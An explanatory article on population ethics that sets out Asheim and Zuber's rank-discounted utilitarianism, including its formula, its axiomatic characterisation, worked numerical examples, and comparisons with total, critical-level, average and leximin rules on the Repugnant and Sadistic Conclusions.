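# Rank-discounted utilitarianism and the Repugnant Conclusion: Asheim and Zuber's proposal

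## The Repugnant Conclusion and the rank-discounted formula

Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics, compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It usually represents each outcome as a list of well-being levels, one per person, where well-being means how good a whole life is for the person living it. Zero is the neutral level, above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, the comparison depends on how much well-being there is and who gets it. When the numbers differ, it also depends on how much an extra life is worth, especially if adding that life makes the others worse.

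The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed one such view, rank-discounted utilitarianism, in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (2014), where they call it "rank-discounted critical-level generalized utilitarianism". It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's well-being a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each step up the ranking.

### The trouble with adding lives up

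The simplest rule for comparing populations of different sizes is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being. Ten people at well-being level 10 have a total of 100, and 101 people at level 1 have a total of 101, so total utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher. If the ten people were better off, a larger number of people at level 1 would still outrank them. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the result that, for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better. In *Rank-additive population axiology*, Pivato (2018) gives the example of a hundred trillion people with barely tolerable lives outranking ten billion with much better ones.

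An obvious way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to count an extra life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some critical level. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts this level, a constant c, from each person's well-being and adds up the results. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that when c is above 0, extra lives of very low positive well-being make things worse, so no number of them can be better than an excellent population. Economists usually work with a slightly more general version, which first converts well-being x into utility u(x), where u is an increasing function. Each person then contributes u(x) − u(c).

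The repair creates another problem. If c = 1 and utility equals well-being, a person at 0.5 has a life worth living but contributes −0.5, so 23 such people contribute −11.5. One person at −10, whose life is terrible, contributes −11. The rule therefore ranks the 23 lives worth living below the single terrible one. If the terrible life were even worse, the same ranking would hold with enough people at 0.5. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name "Very Sadistic Conclusion" to the claim that for any population, however terrible its lives, some population consisting only of lives worth living is worse.

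Choosing a tiny c doesn't help much. At c = 0.01, 2,003 people at 0.005 still come out worse than the person at −10, though it took only 23 people at 0.5 before. A large number of mediocre lives can also still outweigh a few much better ones when c is positive, provided the mediocre lives are just above c. With c = 1, ten people at 10 are worth 90, and 901 people at 1.1 are worth slightly more. Critical-level utilitarianism therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion if c = 0 and the Very Sadistic Conclusion if c is positive.

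Asheim and Zuber argue that both results arise because, under the rule, each additional person at a given level of well-being contributes exactly as much as the one before, so enough such people can outweigh anything weighed against them. If they are right, a rule that caps the total contribution of any one level, as theirs does, should avoid both conclusions.

### The formula

For a population x of n people, the rank-discounted value is

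V(x) = Σ β^r · (u(x[r]) − u(c)), summed over the ranks r = 1, 2, …, n.

The better of two populations is the one with the higher V, whatever their sizes. The parts are these:

- x[r] is the well-being of the person at rank r, where rank 1 belongs to the worst off and rank n to the best off. Ties can go either way without affecting the sum.
- β, the rank discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The person at rank r gets weight β^r, so at β = 0.9 the weights run 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on.
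- u turns well-being into utility. It has to be continuous and increasing. It may also be concave, in which case a gain is worth less the better off its recipient already is, and this adds to the priority that the weights already give the worse off.
- c, the critical-level parameter, is zero or higher. A newcomer at exactly c leaves the value unchanged if nobody else is above c, because the newcomer contributes nothing and costs nobody any weight.

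When some people are above c, a newcomer at c ranks below them, which moves each of them up one rank and reduces their weights. The newcomer's life then has to be better than c for the addition to break even. For example, with β = 0.9, utility equal to well-being and c = 0 (the values used from here on unless stated otherwise), adding one person to ten people at 10 breaks even if the newcomer's well-being is about 6.51.

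Notation varies a little between papers. Some use β^(r−1) so that the weights start at 1, which divides every population's value by β. Writing 1/β as a separate symbol, such as ρ, only relabels it. Neither difference changes any ranking.

### Why the sum has a ceiling

Suppose everybody in a population has the same well-being z. Its value is z times the sum of the weights, S = β + β² + … + β^n. Multiply S by β and subtract the result from S, and all the middle terms cancel, leaving (1 − β)S = β − β^(n+1). Hence

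S = β(1 − β^n) / (1 − β),

which rises with n but never reaches β/(1 − β). At β = 0.9 that ceiling is 9. Ten people at 10 have weights summing to about 5.86 and a value of about 58.6. A population at 1, whether it holds a thousand people or a trillion, has a value below 9. The Repugnant Conclusion fails because there is a population with excellent lives that no number of lives at 1 can beat.

The rule lets larger numbers make up for lower wellbeing, but only within limits. Three people at 1 (value 2.44) outrank one person at 2 (value 1.8), but seven people at 2 (value 9.39) outrank any number at 1. It takes 26 people at 7 to outrank ten people at 10, whereas total utilitarianism would require only 15. With these parameters, no number of people at a level below 6.51, the break-even level given above, can outrank ten people at 10.

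Readers may find the cap too low. One person at 10 has a value of exactly 9, so a single excellent life outranks a trillion lives at 1. That result depends heavily on β = 0.9, which keeps the arithmetic short. At β = 0.999, the cap is 999, and it takes 106 people at 10 to outrank every population at 1. But for every β below 1, some number of people at 10 outranks every population at 1.

The formula also sets a lower limit on the value of a population of lives worth living, so it avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion. When c = 1, lives between 0 and 1 count against a population, but the combined value of any number of people at 0.5 stays above −4.5. More generally, anyone with a life worth living contributes more than −1 before weighting, so a population made up only of such lives has a value above −9. One person at −10 has a value of 0.9 × (−11) = −9.9, which is worse than any such population.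 Seven people at −1 are also worse, with a value of −9.39.

A milder problem remains at c = 1, where lives worth living can still rank below a life that isn't. For example, five people at 0.5 (value −1.84) rank below one person at −1 (value −1.8). The bound rules this out for some populations of lives not worth living, which is enough to avoid the Very Sadistic Conclusion. The problem doesn't arise at c = 0, since lives worth living then always have a positive total value and lives not worth living a negative one.

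The idea of a cap is older than the 2014 paper. Pivato credits the economist Tyler Cowen with noticing in 2004 that the Repugnant Conclusion resembles the Saint Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a gamble whose prizes grow without limit as their probabilities shrink. In both, something valuable shrinks along one dimension while growing without limit along another, and Cowen suggested bounding the value of each dimension. The philosopher Theodore Sider had already formulated a rule with geometric weights in 1991, as a counterexample to a conjectured impossibility result, though he did not recommend it. Among people with lives worth living, Sider's rule gives the largest weight to the *best* off. It assigns 10.62 to a pair with welfare levels of 10 and 2, and 10.26 to a pair with 6 each, so it ranks the unequal pair higher. Asheim and Zuber's ordering counts from the worst off instead, which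 keeps the cap but favors equality. It assigns 9.9 to the unequal pair and still assigns 10.26 to the equal pair.

### From generations to populations

Geometric weights come from the economics of long-term policy, where they usually apply to dates. The standard rule for comparing consumption paths multiplies the utility of generation t by β^t or β^(t−1), so people born later count for less. The economist Frank Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible". But the economist James Mirrlees calculated that undiscounted utilitarianism could require present generations to save up to half their net income, and John Rawls complained that it may impose heavy sacrifices on poorer generations for the sake of later ones that are far better off.

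In *Justifying social discounting* (2011, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2012), Zuber and Asheim proposed keeping the geometric weights but attaching them to rank instead of date. If three successive generations have well-being levels of 2, 5 and 10, and the weights are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, discounting by date and discounting by rank both give 13.14, because the order of birth matches the order of well-being. If the order of birth is reversed, the date-discounted value rises to 14.51 only because the best life comes earlier, while the rank-discounted value stays at 13.14.

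Rank-discounted utilitarianism treats people equally in the sense that the total stays the same if two people swap lives. The weights are unequal, but they depend on how well off each person is relative to others, with the worst off getting the largest, so two people who swapped lives would also swap weights. Discounting by date fails this test because a person's date of birth fixes their weight, however badly their life goes. Rank discounting expresses an aversion to inequality.

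Rank-discounted utilitarianism also falls between undiscounted utilitarianism and leximin on the sacrifice problem. Suppose every generation is at 10, and the present one could give up 1 unit so that each later generation gains a small amount. Under undiscounted utilitarianism, the sacrifice is an improvement however small the gain, given enough generations. Under leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst off, and so on with no trade-offs, it is never an improvement. Under rank discounting, the present generation's loss has weight 0.9, and the weights of all later generations together stay below 8.1, so the sacrifice is an improvement only if each of them gains more than about 0.11.

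Zuber and Asheim find that if later generations are richer despite climate change, more aversion to inequality means a higher discount rate and more gradual emission cuts. If climate change leaves them poorer than the present generation, the discount rate should turn negative, which calls for strong action now.

The 2012 paper considered an infinite sequence of generations, so its rule needed an extension to cover streams that cannot be arranged from worst to best. In the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, …, for example, the 1 would have to come after infinitely many zeros. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, questioned whether indifference to *every* reshuffling is appropriate when generations never end. The 2014 paper deals only with finite populations, where a worst-to-best order always exists.

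The proposal began with a different problem. The earlier model took the generations as given, but extreme climate change might leave the earth unable to support anything like its present population, so the choice of policy could affect how many people ever live. In an earlier draft, *Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion*, Asheim and Zuber (2012) regarded a population that changes for reasons outside the policy as a straightforward generalisation, in which ranks belong to individuals instead of generations. A population that depends on the policy being evaluated was harder to handle, because the rule then needs a value for a life that is never lived. They introduced the parameter c for that purpose. The published paper supports the combined formula with seven axioms, and shows that it alone satisfies all seven.

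### Gambles and uncertain existence

Rank-discounted utilitarianism has a similar name to rank-dependent expected utility, a theory of choice under risk that the economist John Quiggin first derived from axioms in 1982. Quiggin's theory describes how somebody might evaluate a gamble by ordering the possible outcomes from worst to best and replacing their probabilities with decision weights that depend on that order. Only one of the outcomes will occur, and the weights always add up to 1. Rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people, all of whom exist, and the total weight grows with their number. Rank-dependent expected utility therefore has nothing corresponding to population size, which is where the Repugnant Conclusion comes from.

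The two ideas meet in a working paper on risk. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, describe each potential person by two numbers, a level of well-being and a probability of existing. They line people up from worst off to best off as before, but each person now takes up a stretch of the line as long as their probability. The position along the line, ρ, is the probability-adjusted rank, and the value of the population is

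∫ e^(−δρ) · (u(x[ρ]) − u(c)) dρ,

taken from 0 to the sum of all the probabilities. The discount rate δ does the work of β, with β = e^(−δ). If everybody exists for certain, each person occupies a stretch of length 1 and the integral ranks populations exactly as the original sum does.

If the probabilities add up to 1, the formula becomes a special case of rank-dependent expected utility. For example, one person with an even chance of a life at 2 or a life at 10 is modelled as two possible people, each with probability 0.5. At β = 0.9, the worse life gets a decision weight of about 0.513 and the better one about 0.487, so the prospect is worth 5.89, a little under its average of 6.

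The same device accounts for the risk of human extinction. As δ approaches zero, the formula's weight on each generation approaches that generation's probability of existing. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, justified discounting the future in this way. When δ is above zero, the weights also depend on rank. If later generations are better off, both rank and extinction risk reduce their weight; otherwise, the two may have opposite effects.

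In *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, a later version of the working paper, Asheim and Zuber (2016) acknowledge that the rule has some awkward results. A planner who follows it may later want to abandon today's best plan, because the ranking of the remaining options depends on past people and even on possibilities that never came about. If everybody has the same well-being, only the expected number of people matters, so the rule ranks five billion people for certain and an even chance of ten billion or nobody equally.

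## The seven axioms and what they prove

Asheim and Zuber prove in Theorem 1 that only rank-discounted rules satisfy all seven axioms. The axioms don't determine β, c or u, so rules with β = 0.9 and β = 0.999 both satisfy them. But anyone who rejects every rank-discounted rule has to reject at least one axiom.

### The axioms

The notation x ≿ y means that population x is at least as good as population y, x ≻ y means that x is better, and x ~ y means that they are equally good. The population (x, z) is x plus one person at level z, and (z)ₙ is n people all at level z. The examples use the same β, u and c as before.

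1. Order: ≿ is complete, reflexive and transitive. Two people at 10 and a billion people at 1, for example, must have some ranking.
2. Continuity: for any x with n people, the sets {y : y ≿ x} and {y : x ≿ y} of n-person populations are closed, so tiny changes in well-being can't cause a jump. Leximin fails here. It ranks (1.9, 100), (1.99, 100), (1.999, 100) and so on below (2, 2), but it ranks their limit, (2, 100), above (2, 2).
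3. Suppes–Sen: if x and y have the same size, x[r] ≥ y[r] at every rank and x[r] > y[r] at some rank, then x ≻ y. So (5, 3) ≻ (2, 5), whoever the people are.
4. Existence independence of the best off: if x and y have the same size and z is at least as high as anyone in either, then (x, z) ≿ (y, z) if and only if x ≿ y. Adding a person at 10 to (2, 8) and to (4, 5) raises both values by 7.29.
5. Existence independence of the worst off: if z is no higher than anyone in x or y, then (x, z) ≿ (y, z) if and only if x ≿ y, even when the sizes differ. Adding a person at 1 to (2, 4) and to a single person at 5 multiplies both values by 0.9 and then adds 0.9 to each.
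6. Existence of a critical level: there are a c ≥ 0 and a size n such that (x, c) ~ x for every n-person x with nobody above c. For example, (−3, −1) and (−3, −1, 0) both have a value of −3.51.
7. Existence of egalitarian equivalence: if x ≻ y, there is a level z such that, for every N, x ≻ (z)ₙ ≻ y for some n ≥ N. One person at 10 (value 9) is better than one person at 5 (value 4.5), and every population of ten or more people at 0.8 falls between them, because its value never reaches 7.2.

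Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, call the first three axioms uncontroversial in population economics. The independence axioms are weaker than the usual one, which critical-level utilitarianism satisfies and which allows the newcomer any level of well-being. Asheim and Zuber require independence only when the newcomer is the worst off or the best off, and in the second case only when the two populations are the same size. Rank discounting needs the equal-size restriction. For example, the pair (2, 4) has a value of 5.04 and ranks above one person at 5, whose value is 4.5. If a person at 10 joins each population, the values become 12.33 and 12.6, and the order reverses because the newcomer has rank 3 in the larger population and rank 2 in the smaller.

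Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies the first six axioms and fails only egalitarian equivalence. For example, under total utilitarianism (critical level zero), no z works when the better population is one person at 10 and the worse is one person at 5. Enough people at any positive level add up to more than 10, and people at zero or below never add up to more than 5.

### From the axioms to the formula

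It is routine to check that the formula satisfies the axioms. The other direction takes four lemmas.

Lemma 1 uses the first five axioms and compares only populations of the same size. The two independence axioms make it possible to ignore people at the very top or bottom who are equally well off in both populations, and a theorem by the economist William Gorman extends this to people at any rank. As Asheim and Zuber (2018) explain in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, the levels of people who are equally well off in both populations then don't affect the ranking, provided nobody's rank changes. The economist Udo Ebert showed in 1988 that a continuous ranking that has this property and respects Suppes–Sen adds up a separate function for each rank, u₁(x[1]) + u₂(x[2]) + … + uₙ(x[n]).

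Independence of the best off makes these functions the same in populations of every size. Independence of the worst off then determines how they are related. When a newcomer joins at the bottom, everybody else moves up one rank, so u₂ now applies where u₁ did, u₃ where u₂ did, and so on. The ranking of populations has to stay the same, which is possible only if each function is the previous one multiplied by a common factor β, so the weights are geometric. At this stage β can be any positive number. A β of 1 gives everybody equal weight, and a larger β gives more weight to the better off.

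Lemma 2 adds the critical-level axiom and covers populations of different sizes, as long as nobody is above c. We add people at c to the smaller population, each of whom makes no difference, until the sizes match. For example, if c = 0, we can compare one person at −4 with (−2, −1) by adding a person at 0 to the first population. This gives (−4, 0), which has a value of −3.6, while (−2, −1) has a value of −2.61. The axiom guarantees that adding a person at c makes no difference for only one population size, but independence of the worst off extends this to the others. For a smaller population, we add badly-off people to reach the required size, add the person at c, and then remove the badly-off people.

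Lemma 3 uses egalitarian equivalence to show that β is below 1. Suppose β were 1, and compare one person at −1 with one at −2. The axiom requires some level z such that arbitrarily large populations with everyone at z rank between the two. This level must be negative, since any number of people at 0 or above is better than one person at −1. But without discounting, enough people at any negative level add up to −2 or less, such as 200 people at −0.01. With β above 1 it takes fewer people, so the axiom rules out that case too.

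So far the formula covers only populations with nobody above c. Lemma 4 extends it to the rest by adding the same number of badly-off people to both populations being compared. To compare one person at 10 with two people at 6, for example, we can add two people at −5 to each. By the same-size formula, (−5, −5, 10) is exactly as good as three people at about −0.52, and (−5, −5, 6, 6) is as good as four people at about −0.08. The formula already applies to these equal populations because nobody in them is above 0, and it ranks the four people higher, at −0.24 against −1.26. By independence of the worst off, removing the two people at −5 from both populations doesn't change the ranking. Two people at 6 are therefore better than one at 10, which agrees with their values of 10.26 and 9. The method works for any pair of populations because, when β is below 1, adding enough people at the bottom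 gives them almost all the weight.

### A neutral level that depends on who else exists

The critical-level axiom only covers populations with nobody above c, but the theorem determines how adding a person affects the value of any other population. The pair (10, 10) has a value of 17.1. Adding a newcomer at 0 moves both people up a rank, which reduces the value to 15.39. The newcomer's weight is 0.9, so the newcomer must be at 1.9 to make up the loss of 1.71. For k people all at y, the neutral level is y(1 − β^k). When y is 10, this is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 9.95 for fifty.

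Asheim and Zuber show that whenever somebody is above c, the neutral level lies strictly between c and the level of the best-off person. It must be below the best-off person's level because adding someone at that level increases value and reduces nobody else's weight. Only the people above c affect the neutral level. For example, the neutral level for (10, 10) is still 1.9 if a third person already exists at −5.

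### The two ends of the range for β

Theorem 2 describes the rule as β approaches either of its limits. As β nears 1, the weights even out and the rule approaches critical-level utilitarianism with the same u and c. Ten people at 10 rank above 101 people at 1 until β reaches about 0.99978. Above that, the 101 people rank higher, as they do under total utilitarianism. Ties are an exception, because total utilitarianism treats (5, 5) and (4, 6) as equally good, while every β below 1 puts (5, 5) first.

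As β nears 0, nearly all the weight goes to the worst off and the rule approaches leximin. At β = 0.9, (1, 100) ranks well above (2, 2), but it ranks below (2, 2) once β falls below about 0.01. Copying both populations many times while β stays fixed has a similar effect. Leximin needs a convention for comparing populations of different sizes. The version in the theorem, which Arrhenius suggested, compares people rank by rank until the smaller population runs out, and if they are tied, it compares the remaining people with c. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson had proposed first adding people at c to the smaller population until the sizes match. With c = 0, their version ranks two people at 1 above one person at 10, because it compares (1, 1) with (0, 10). The limit of rank-discounted utilitarianism as β nears 0 ranks the one person higher.

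### How much egalitarian equivalence assumes

Asheim and Zuber call egalitarian equivalence the key axiom for avoiding the Repugnant and Very Sadistic Conclusions, but point out that it is weaker than a ban on them. This matters because a proof that a rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is less interesting if one of the axioms simply forbids it. They give a rule that satisfies the axiom and still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = 0 and utility equal to well-being, a population's value under this rule is its average well-being if the number of people is odd, and its total if the number is even. Ten people at 10 have a value of 100, and 102 people at 1 have a value of 102. For any excellent population, a large enough even number of people at 1 has a higher value. The axiom still holds, because odd-sized populations at level z have value z however large they are, and some z always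 lies between two different values.

The counterexample works only with the published wording of the axiom, which requires that some arbitrarily large populations at z fall between x and y. Asheim and Zuber's 2012 draft required *every* sufficiently large population at z to do so. The odd-and-even rule fails that version because the value it assigns to even-sized populations keeps growing with their size.

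Spears and Stefánsson consider the odd-and-even rule too implausible to matter. They show that egalitarian equivalence rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, without help from most of the other axioms, for any transitive ranking that satisfies Suppes–Sen and two mild conditions:

- If (x)ₘ ≻ (x)ₙ for some m > n, then (x)ₖ ≿ (x)ₘ for every k ≥ m. In other words, if enlarging a population of equally well-off people was an improvement, enlarging it further doesn't undo any of that improvement.
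- If x ≤ 0 and m ≥ n, then (x)ₙ ≿ (x)ₘ. More people at zero or below is never better.

They suppose that the Repugnant Conclusion holds, so that n people at some low positive level x are better than k people at an excellent level y. Egalitarian equivalence then requires a level z at which arbitrarily large populations rank between these two populations, but no z works. If z is zero or negative, k people at z are worse than k people at y, and adding more people at z doesn't help. If z is positive but below x, the Repugnant Conclusion implies that some larger number of people at z are better than the n people at x, and by the first condition any still larger population at z is better too. If z is x or higher, a population at z is at least as good as an equally large one at a lower positive level, which is better than the n people at x once it is large enough.

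The odd-and-even rule violates the first condition, since it ranks two people at 1 above one but three below two. Spears and Stefánsson know of no approach defended in the literature that rejects either condition. So Asheim and Zuber are right that their axiom is logically weaker than a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, but the only additional rules it allows are ones that nobody seems to want. The other axioms determine which of the rules that avoid the conclusion remains. Average utilitarianism also satisfies egalitarian equivalence and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it fails the critical-level axiom.

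Spears and Stefánsson's other result keeps the first six axioms and replaces egalitarian equivalence with same-number independence. This axiom requires that the ranking of two options with the same number of people not depend on the levels of people the choice doesn't affect. In symbols, (x, u) ≿ (y, u) if and only if (x, v) ≿ (y, v), where x and y have the same size and so do u and v. These seven axioms characterise critical-level utilitarianism, because same-number independence forces the β from Lemma 1 to equal 1.

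Lemma 1 contains a similar property, but it applies only when nobody's rank changes. Same-number independence drops this restriction, and rank-discounted utilitarianism violates it. Suppose two people could be at 1 and 14 or at 6 and 8, and a third is at 20 either way. The rule ranks 1 and 14 higher, by 26.82 to 26.46. If the third person is at 7 instead, the rule ranks 6 and 8 higher, by 16.90 to 16.78. Spears and Stefánsson argue that ordinary policy evaluation assumes same-number independence whenever it leaves out people whom a policy doesn't affect, such as those who lived in the past.

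The first six axioms do not determine β, so the choice between the two rules depends on the seventh. Pivato derives the geometric form from a different set of axioms, without assuming egalitarian equivalence. Pivato states the result for β between 0 and 1, but total utilitarianism satisfies the same axioms, so excluding β = 1 requires a further condition.

### Bounded misery

Egalitarian equivalence also applies to lives that are not worth living. Spears and Stefánsson point out that, because one person at −1 is better than one at −2, there must be some negative level z such that arbitrarily large populations at z are better than the one person at −2. In the running example, −0.15 is such a level, since any number of people at −0.15 has a value above −1.35, while one person at −2 has a value of −1.8.

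The value of a population with everyone at −1 never falls as low as −9, so any number of people at −1 is better than one person at −11, whose value is −9.9. Total utilitarianism would reverse that ranking at twelve people. Each extra life at −1 lowers the value by less than the one before, and going from a hundred such lives to a billion lowers it by less than 0.0003. In general, one person at −1/(1 − β) or below is worse than any number of people at −1. A higher β only moves this threshold, which is −1,000 at β = 0.999.

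Spears and Stefánsson note that average utilitarianism has the same problem, but the objection is still serious. Pivato observes that if a trillion people suffer terribly, the last of those lives intuitively adds as much evil to the world as the first. Someone can believe this and still think there should be a limit to how much value barely good lives can add.

The first six axioms rule out that combination, because Lemma 1 gives good and bad lives the same β. The lower bound is needed to prevent the Very Sadistic Conclusion when c is positive, but at c = 0 it is only a drawback. Pivato describes another family of rules, which treat lives above and below zero separately and can cap the value of good lives while counting every miserable life in full. But within that family, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with favouring equality among people whose lives are worth living.

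## Which population conclusions the rule avoids and which it accepts

Asheim and Zuber compare rank-discounted utilitarianism with its main rivals on nine conclusions and principles from population ethics. The rule does well on eight, though two of those results require conditions on u. It fails Mere Addition, the principle that adding a life worth living never makes a population worse. It also implies the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion, which isn't among the nine.

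### How the rule compares with its rivals

Most of the rivals are number-dampened rules, which multiply the average of u(x) − u(c) across a population by f(n), a positive function of population size. The rule is critical-level utilitarianism if f(n) = n and average utilitarianism if f(n) = 1. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng introduced this family in 1989 for c = 0.

In Proposition 2, Asheim and Zuber prove that every number-dampened rule leads to the Repugnant Conclusion or the Very Sadistic Conclusion, or violates the Negative Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding a life not worth living always makes a population worse. Average utilitarianism violates the principle because adding a person at −1 to a population of one person at −10 raises the average to −5.5. Under rank discounting, the same addition lowers the value from −9 to −9.81. Rank-discounted utilitarianism avoids both conclusions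 and satisfies the principle for any u.

Proposition 1 is more demanding. It replaces the Repugnant Conclusion with the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough population with lives barely above the critical level c outranks any population with excellent lives. It also adds the Weak Non-Sadism Condition, which requires that, for some negative wellbeing level and some number of people, adding that many people at that level is never better than adding any number of people with lives worth living, whoever else exists. Every number-dampened rule either leads to the Weak Repugnant Conclusion or violates the condition. Rank-discounted utilitarianism avoids the conclusion and satisfies the condition, provided that u is bounded above.

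The proviso that utility has an upper bound matters. Suppose utility never exceeds 100 and a life at −1 has utility −1. At β = 0.9 and c = 0, adding 44 people at −1 is then never better than adding lives worth living. The 44 newcomers cut the weight of everybody above them by more than 99%, and the remaining weight is too small to make up for 44 bad lives. But if utility equals well-being, as in the running example, the result reverses when somebody is well off enough. Starting from one person at 10,000, adding 44 people at −1 gives a value of 78.4, while adding a hundred people at 0.1 gives 1.1, because the larger group pushes the excellent life further up the ranking, where it gets less weight.

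The full comparison is as follows, with "yes" always the desirable answer. Leximin here is Arrhenius's version.

| | Rank-discounted | Total (c = 0) | Critical-level (c > 0) | Average | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the Weak Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
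| Weak Non-Sadism Condition | If u is bounded above | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Negative Mere Addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strong Quality Addition | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | If u is not too convex | If u is concave | If u is concave | If u is concave | Yes |
| Mere Addition | No | Yes | No | No | No |

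Leximin does well on nearly as many criteria as rank discounting, but it leads to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, in which one person outranks any number of people who are very slightly worse off. Average utilitarianism also leads to this conclusion, ranking one person at 10.1 above a billion at 10. Leximin goes further and ranks one person at 10.1 above any population whose worst-off member is at 10, however well off the others are. Asheim and Zuber think this disqualifies leximin. Their own rule ranks one person above any number of worse-off people only when the gap is wider. At β = 0.9, two people at 10 outrank one at 18, but one person at 100 outranks any number at 10.

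Strong Quality Addition requires that, whoever else exists, adding some number of people at a high wellbeing level is better than adding any larger number at some lower positive level. Under rank discounting, adding seven people at 2 is always better than adding eight or more at 1. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism requires that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

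### Mere Addition

Adding a person at welfare level 1 to (10, 10) lowers the value from 17.1 to 16.29, because 1 is below that pair's neutral level of 1.9. The rule therefore ranks the larger population as worse, even though nobody is worse off and the newcomer's life is worth living.

The best defence is that accepting Mere Addition has worse consequences. The philosopher Erik Carlson proved that, together with Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, it implies something much like the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we start with ten people at 10 and add a thousand people at 1. By Mere Addition, the enlarged population is at least as good as the original. Its average is about 1.09, so by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, 1,010 people at 1.1 would be better still, and therefore better than the original ten. By adding more people at levels closer to zero, we can make the final level as close to zero as we like.

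In *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, Carlson (1998) traces this choice between three unappealing options to Parfit and credits Ng with first stating it explicitly. Total utilitarianism accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, Sider's rule gives up Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, and Asheim and Zuber's rule gives up Mere Addition. Their rule blocks the argument at its first step, because adding the thousand people at 1 lowers the value from 58.6 to about 9.

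This explains why a rule might violate Mere Addition, but not why it should do so as often as rank discounting does at β = 0.9. If fifty people are at 10, adding another person makes things worse under the rule unless that person is at 9.95 or above. Few people who reject Mere Addition because of the Repugnant Conclusion were thinking of lives as good as 9.9.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Adding ten people at 1 to (10, 10) gives a value of 11.82, while adding one person at −0.1 gives 15.30. The rule therefore ranks adding one life not worth living above adding ten lives worth living, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. This can happen even when the added life is far below neutral. Adding one person at −7 gives 9.09, which is slightly better than adding a hundred people at 1.

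The rule avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion, which compares whole populations. The Sadistic Conclusion instead concerns adding people to an existing population. When the newcomers join people who are better off, ten newcomers reduce those people's weights far more than one does. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, show that under weak conditions a ranking satisfies Mere Addition exactly when it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Their result covers rank-dependent rules.

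Pivato shows that whether such a rule implies the Sadistic Conclusion depends on who gets a rank. Asheim and Zuber's rule is "actualist", meaning that it ranks only people who exist. Sider's is "possibilist", meaning that it ranks everybody who could exist and assigns zero to those who don't. This leaves infinitely many zeros between the good lives and the bad ones, so the rule has to rank good lives from the best off down and bad lives from the worst off up. Adding a person at 1 replaces one of the zeros and doesn't change the rank of anyone better off. Sider's rule therefore avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. At β = 0.9, it also gives (10, 10) a value of 17.1, but adding ten people at 1 raises the value to 21.85, while adding one person at −0.1 lowers it to 17.01.

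The drawback is the preference for inequality already seen in Sider's rule, and Pivato proves that no possibilist rule of this additive kind can avoid it entirely. A rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the value of each further life at some low positive level shrinks fast enough for the total to stay finite. But a rule that favours equality must treat a small benefit to someone further down the list as worth at least as much as the same benefit to someone better off, so the value can't shrink at all.

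Pivato's compromise is to favour equality only in transfers that involve nobody whose wellbeing is between zero and some threshold. This avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but Pivato admits that it may seem "rather stingy", since it leaves out people whose lives are barely worth living. Rank discounting gives these people nearly the highest priority.

Other kinds of rule can avoid both conclusions and favour equality throughout. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs one by adding an increasing function of total utility that never exceeds some ceiling to the geometric mean of everybody's well-being. The geometric mean is set to zero if anybody's well-being is zero or negative.

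Suppose utility equals well-being and the bounded part is 1 − e^(−total). Ten people at well-being 10 then have a value of about 11, and no population at well-being 1 can exceed 2. Lives not worth living reduce the geometric mean to zero, so adding them is never better than adding good lives.

But adding one person at zero also reduces the geometric mean to zero. A trillion people at a million, plus one person at zero, have a value of at most 1, less than the 1.63 of a single person at 1. Sakamoto gives the example of a "galactic utopia" that one such life can ruin, and considers the rule unacceptable.

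The fragility is hard to remove. Sakamoto proves that any continuous rule that avoids both conclusions and meets two mild conditions on equality and well-being must have a version of it. Under any such rule, there is some population for which no gain to the existing people can make up for adding one person at zero well-being. Giving up continuity allows another rule, but under that rule a single life slightly below zero outweighs any benefit to people above zero.

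### How close to 1 must β be?

At β = 0.9, the person at rank 50 has a weight of about 0.005, so the rule nearly ignores most people in even a small village. Populations of billions need a β much closer to 1, and whether the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion then depends on how close it is. Parfit's original example had ten billion people with excellent lives. If each has a well-being of 100 and utility equals well-being, total utilitarianism ranks this population below any population of more than a trillion people at 1. With β = 1 − 10⁻¹², rank discounting ranks it below a population at 1 once that population exceeds about 5.3 trillion. With β = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, rank discounting ranks the ten billion above any number of people at 1.

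Even at the higher β, the Repugnant Conclusion as defined is false, because it would have to hold for *every* excellent population. With 10.1 billion people at 100 instead of ten billion, no number of people at 1 would be enough. But this would hardly reassure someone who finds the ten-billion case repugnant.

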